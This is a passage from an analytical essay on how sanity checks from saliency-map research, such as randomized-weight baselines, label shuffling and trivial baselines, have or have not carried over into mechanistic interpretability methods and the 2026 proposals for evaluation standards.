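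They tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a comparison between two tokens. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two groups by whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true. When it was false, the answer depended only on $o_3$. Interventions at that place worked within each group but often failed between them, so it probably tracked $o_3$ rather than the answer.

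The second group is weaker evidence than the first. Whenever "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, the answer is true regardless of $o_3$, so almost any swap within that group will give the predicted result. But the split was informative. When Li and colleagues added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to their hypothesis as a separate step, they found a place in the network that matched it almost perfectly. Repeating the procedure led them to $o_1$ and to the complete formula.

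Selecting the inputs on which an explanation works could also make a bad explanation look good. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the boundary between the groups isn't an accident of the sample. The formula they recovered gives the same answer for every input as another formula, "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)". Two algorithms both fitted the XOR networks perfectly, so a near-perfect score for one formula doesn't rule out the other. To test the second formula, a researcher would have to run the same search for its intermediate steps and see whether the search fails.

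## How the lesson reached mechanistic interpretability

By 2025, researchers had tried probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstractions on random networks. Some cite the 2018 saliency paper as the basis for their tests. Others may have taken the idea from it without citing it, or may have thought of the same test themselves.

### From saliency maps to single neurons

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (October 2020), Leavitt and Morcos explicitly linked saliency maps to studies of single neurons, presenting both as cases of the same mistake of trusting a result because it looked or sounded right.

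Researchers who study single neurons often collect the images that activate a neuron most, or generate an image that does, and then name the neuron after what they see. The image can mislead them, because a method that searches for the single best input may return a plain grey square for a neuron that responds to random static. The name can also mislead, as when other researchers switched off the "sentiment neuron" in a well-known language network and found that the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

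Leavitt and Morcos applied the 2018 paper's reasoning but did not repeat its test. They recommended comparing every striking example with a baseline, as the 2018 paper had compared saliency maps with an edge detector, and asked how many units would respond mainly to one class by chance. They also asked whether networks need such units. Switching units off can't answer this, because a trained network has adapted to having them. In earlier work they had therefore trained networks with a penalty on class-selective units. These networks largely did without such units and sometimes performed better.

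Their acknowledgements thank Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, and Sara Hooker, who led the work on the retraining benchmark. Their references include Alain and Bengio's probes but not the random sentence encoders that Conneau and colleagues had published two years earlier. They knew about the saliency result but apparently not about these language baselines.

The warning also came early enough to influence mechanistic interpretability. Leavitt and Morcos listed work by Olah and colleagues from 2017 to 2020 among the studies that relied on visualization or treated selective units as building blocks. Barez and colleagues describe this work as the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability.

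The 2018 result was misdescribed in some later papers. Adebayo and colleagues found that only two methods failed outright when the weights were reinitialized, and that every map changed when the labels were shuffled. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that many methods gave nearly identical maps after either change. Barez and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as showing that gradient-based maps can highlight features to which the model is insensitive, but Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the weights, and the plain gradient passed.

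*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still uses Leavitt and Morcos's standard. According to the paper, causal and mechanistic research meets that standard better than earlier work, usually with weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. To be falsifiable, a claim about a fault in a model would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and criteria for failure. Sparse autoencoders don't yet provide a stable unit, since a dictionary's features depend heavily on the random seed.

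### Separate communities

In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that early research on network internals developed separately in computer vision and language processing, although the two groups asked related questions and sometimes used similar techniques. The name "mechanistic interpretability" caught on later, as the groups converged. Naomi Saphra, one of the survey's co-authors, had written about the subject with Sarah Wiegreffe in *Mechanistic?* (2024).

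Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite *Mechanistic?* for the point that open online communities, such as forums and chat servers, drove much of the research. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite it for the point that words such as "feature" and "circuit" mean different things in different papers. Either of these could slow the spread of a lesson. Someone who learned the field on a forum may never have come across a vision paper from 2018 or a probing paper from 2019. Someone who had read those papers might not have recognized the same problem under another name.

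But forums also carried criticism, such as Stephen Casper's 2023 series on interpretability for engineers. Lan and colleagues cite his argument that mechanistic interpretability needs the rigour of engineering, and his warning against reporting only favourable examples. In 2025, Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues) with researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, including some who had developed the methods. According to Lan and colleagues, the paper warns that studies that don't test their hypotheses extensively leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation.

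### Testing the scores for neuron descriptions

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) credit the 2018 paper as the inspiration for two sanity checks. These test the metrics researchers use to grade a written description of a neuron, a latent or another single unit.

All these metrics compare a list of how strongly the unit activates on each input with a list of whether the described concept is present in that input. Suppose a unit is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct description is "pet". But "animal" also gets a perfect score if a researcher only checks whether the activating pictures fit the description, and "dog" does if the researcher only checks whether pictures that fit the description activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that meet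 both conditions by the number that meet at least one. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

The missing labels test deletes about half of the concept's labels at random, which makes a correct description too narrow. The extra labels test adds about as many random labels as the concept already had, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a metric as passing if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units, in real networks and in simulations.

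Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The other 13 failed, though Oikarinen and colleagues call two of them borderline. The failures include the most common procedure, in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits; extra labels never lowered its score.

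Most failures come from units that are rarely active. If a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs, a description that fits only those 10 has an IoU and an accuracy of 1. If the description also fits 10 other inputs, IoU falls to 0.5, but accuracy, the share of inputs on which description and activity agree, falls only to 0.9999. Sparse autoencoder latents are meant to be rarely active, so the choice of metric matters especially for them.

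Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. To save effort, several groups, including Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, had scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs. Extra labels lowered the ordinary correlation for 99.9 percent of units with uniform sampling, but for only 60 percent with a half-and-half mixture. The rank correlation Bricken and colleagues used failed both tests with this mixture.

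Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the metrics on units whose function they knew, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how well each metric separated right descriptions from wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, and the popular rating procedure scored 0.67. The five metrics that had passed generally scored higher than those that had failed, but the gap was sometimes small. IoU and the F1-score reached 0.814, while one metric that had failed reached 0.809.

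Neither test involves a random network, and passing them wouldn't solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found. A latent in a random transformer that is active only on the word "vegetables" fits its description perfectly, so its IoU is 1. That IoU falls when someone alters the labels, as it should. Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is necessary but not sufficient. They do not cite the later criticism of the 2018 tests by Binder and colleagues or Hedström and colleagues.

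### The citation trail

For each lesson, the table lists an early clear statement from research on saliency maps or probes and another from other work on model internals. Earlier examples may exist.

| Lesson | Saliency maps or probes | Other work on model internals | Does the later work cite the earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing picture is not evidence | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Leavitt and Morcos, 2020 | Yes |
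| Randomize the model | Alain and Bengio, 2016 (probes); Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 (maps) | Bricken and colleagues, 2023; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025 | *Dead Salmons* cites the 2018 paper; not established for Bricken and colleagues |
| Randomize the labels or the task | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018; Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Arora and colleagues, 2024; Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025 | Yes: Arora and colleagues adapt the 2019 control tasks, and Oikarinen and colleagues cite the 2018 paper |
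| Compare with a trivial baseline | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 (edge detector) | Leavitt and Morcos, 2020 | Yes |
| Plant a known answer | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022 | Not established |
| Test on a practical task | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Not established |
| Check the check | Sundararajan and Taly, 2018; Binder and colleagues, 2022 | Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025 | Not Binder and colleagues; not established for Sundararajan and Taly |

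Most of the documented links between saliency research and mechanistic interpretability lead back to the 2018 paper. The debate that followed had less influence, although it offered more useful advice on similarity measures, noise and the choice of task. Planting a known answer and testing on a practical task are common methods in science, so nobody needed saliency research to think of them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has a title very similar to that of the 2018 paper, which may reflect the earlier paper's influence. It was probably written with knowledge of that paper, but "sanity check" is also an ordinary phrase, and a similar title is weaker evidence than a citation.

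### What recent work compares its results with

On July 6, 2026, the company behind the Claude models published *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), which introduces a longer technical paper. In that paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues read words off a model's internal activations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. Like the simplest saliency maps, it uses gradients. The lens measures how the final layer responds to changes in an earlier layer's activations $h_\ell$, and averages the answer over a thousand prompts:

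$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output weights gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

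To test whether these directions are special, Gurnee and colleagues took a concept's vector, found without the lens, and split it into two parts. The first is a combination of 16 lens directions and accounts for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, and the second is the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to replace one concept with another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the first part and 5 percent with the second.

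In a similar experiment on two-step questions, changing the first part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and changing the second part did so in 28 percent. The second figure fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the lens directions for the concept at their original values. The comparison between the two parts is demanding because the second contains most of the information and the strengths are matched. Lens directions are selected for their effect on the model's output, so an advantage in the earlier experiment is partly built in, as the researchers acknowledge, but the two-step result is less expected.

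These comparisons all use the trained model. A network with random weights would be of little use for the swaps, because it couldn't correctly answer how many legs a spider has even without a swap. But a dictionary of random directions could provide a baseline for the 6 to 7 percent figure. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the 16 best of 100,000 random directions account for roughly 6 percent of an arbitrary vector. This share would be smaller in a wider model, and Anthropic doesn't publish the width of its models. The evidence that the lens found real components of a concept therefore comes from the swaps, since the 6 to 7 percent figure isn't enough by itself.

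Other researchers train a language model to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, as in LatentQA, a method Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. Its training data might include an activation from a prompt that asks for "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", together with a question about how the assistant writes. The trained model could answer by recovering the prompt's words from the activation and guessing the answer from them. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found shortcuts like this to be severe and widespread.

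A random network would make a good null model here. Its activations also preserve much of the prompt, so a reader trained on them could probably answer many of the same questions. An easier baseline to run would be to give a language model only the prompt. If it answers equally well, the original result is little evidence of what the activations contain beyond the text.

Evidence from one paper and one family of methods can't establish what most researchers do. Bricken and colleagues included a random baseline for their sparse autoencoder in 2023, and the MIB benchmark from 2025 includes random baselines for circuits. But Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's general problems, and say many methods have not been adequately compared with random activations, single neurons or purely behavioural tests.

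### The 2026 proposals for standards

Lan and colleagues open with a case in which ordinary peer review was not enough. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism of published work, and revise them at any time. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines, and an auditing system would record which claims depend on which experiments. One of their draft guidelines restates the 2018 lesson, with a citation. Researchers should run the method on random models or scrambled labels and verify that its results get worse. They don't specify how much worse, a question nobody had settled for saliency maps. They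 also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, as the short "Sanity Check" sections in saliency papers show.

Anthropic's workspace paper went through something like this review before it appeared. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, and that the report was still changing, partly in response. Those exchanges were by invitation, whereas Lan and colleagues want anyone to be able to take part.

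Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say what kind of causal claim they are making. They borrow three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and apply them to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions |
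| Counterfactual | For this prompt, which the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this one case |

Evidence from one level does not justify a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues place automatic descriptions of latents on the first level, although researchers often present them as the latent's meaning, and note that these descriptions can score highly even for random structure. They consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled conditions. Neural networks are easier to test in this respect than patients or economies, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but this only shows what would have happened for the changes someone has tried.

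Methods at a higher level still need a null model. Interchange interventions, which belong to the second level, can succeed in random networks if the alignment map is flexible enough.

The evaluation framework by Barez and colleagues is the most detailed of the proposals. It asks whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, whether the finding survives new random seeds and paraphrased prompts, whether the identified parts cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. For the causal part, let $M$ be the model's average performance on a behaviour, $M_{-S}$ its performance with the components $S$ replaced by reference activations, and $M_S$ its performance with everything except $S$ replaced. Then

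$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M}$$

If the three values are 4, 1 and 3, both scores are 0.75. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the test with random components of the same size. If replacing the random components leaves a performance of 3.8, their necessity is only 0.05, and the original 0.75 looks like a real finding. If performance falls to 1.2, their necessity is 0.7, and the original score means little because random components score almost as high.

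The framework's step for choosing baselines mentions random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes, but not a network with random weights, although the survey's chapter on probing recommends comparing probes with ones trained on random representations. A practical obstacle to using a random network is that $M$ is close to zero for an untrained network, which makes the two ratios as meaningless as the share of recovered loss. This problem doesn't affect descriptions of latents or reconstruction error, where the random network has proved most useful. Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

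*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 paper for the principle that findings depend on how researchers measure them. Its other principles draw heavily on neuroscience. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the loss of song doesn't show what the silenced region does. Language models can also compensate when researchers switch off an attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Neuroscience had already produced the dead salmon study, so researchers could have learned some of these lessons without reading about saliency maps.

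The proposals are not fully independent, because some share authors. Michael Lan, Narmeen Oozeer and Fazl Barez co-wrote both the call for continuous review and the survey, and Aaron Mueller worked on both the MIB benchmark and the causal criteria. Nobody has yet shown that following any of these standards leads to more reliable findings.

### Late relearning or normal adaptation

One reading of this record is that the field was slow to learn something already in print. Vision and language researchers had separately found by 2018 that random networks can produce impressive results, and Leavitt and Morcos applied the saliency lesson to single neurons in 2020. Yet in 2025, 13 of 18 metrics for neuron descriptions failed a simple check, and in 2026 a survey still listed missing baselines as a problem. Separate communities, with their own vocabulary and publication venues, would explain the delay.

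The other reading is that nobody can test a method before it exists, and each method needs its own null model. Guided Backpropagation was introduced in 2014 and given a randomization test in 2018. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a random transformer in the same 2023 paper that presented their method, and Heap and colleagues followed with a broader test in early 2025. By that measure, sparse autoencoders were tested sooner after their introduction than saliency maps were. Researchers also had to design new tests, because the 2018 comparison of two pictures has no direct counterpart for dictionaries or causal maps.

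The second reading explains the design of the experiments better than it explains the claims people drew from them. Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 and Heap and colleagues in 2025 both began with a broad claim and narrowed it after further tests. Comparing the 2018 paper with its workshop version might have made Heap and colleagues more cautious about their first title, though it would not have shown them how to build a null model for a sparse autoencoder.
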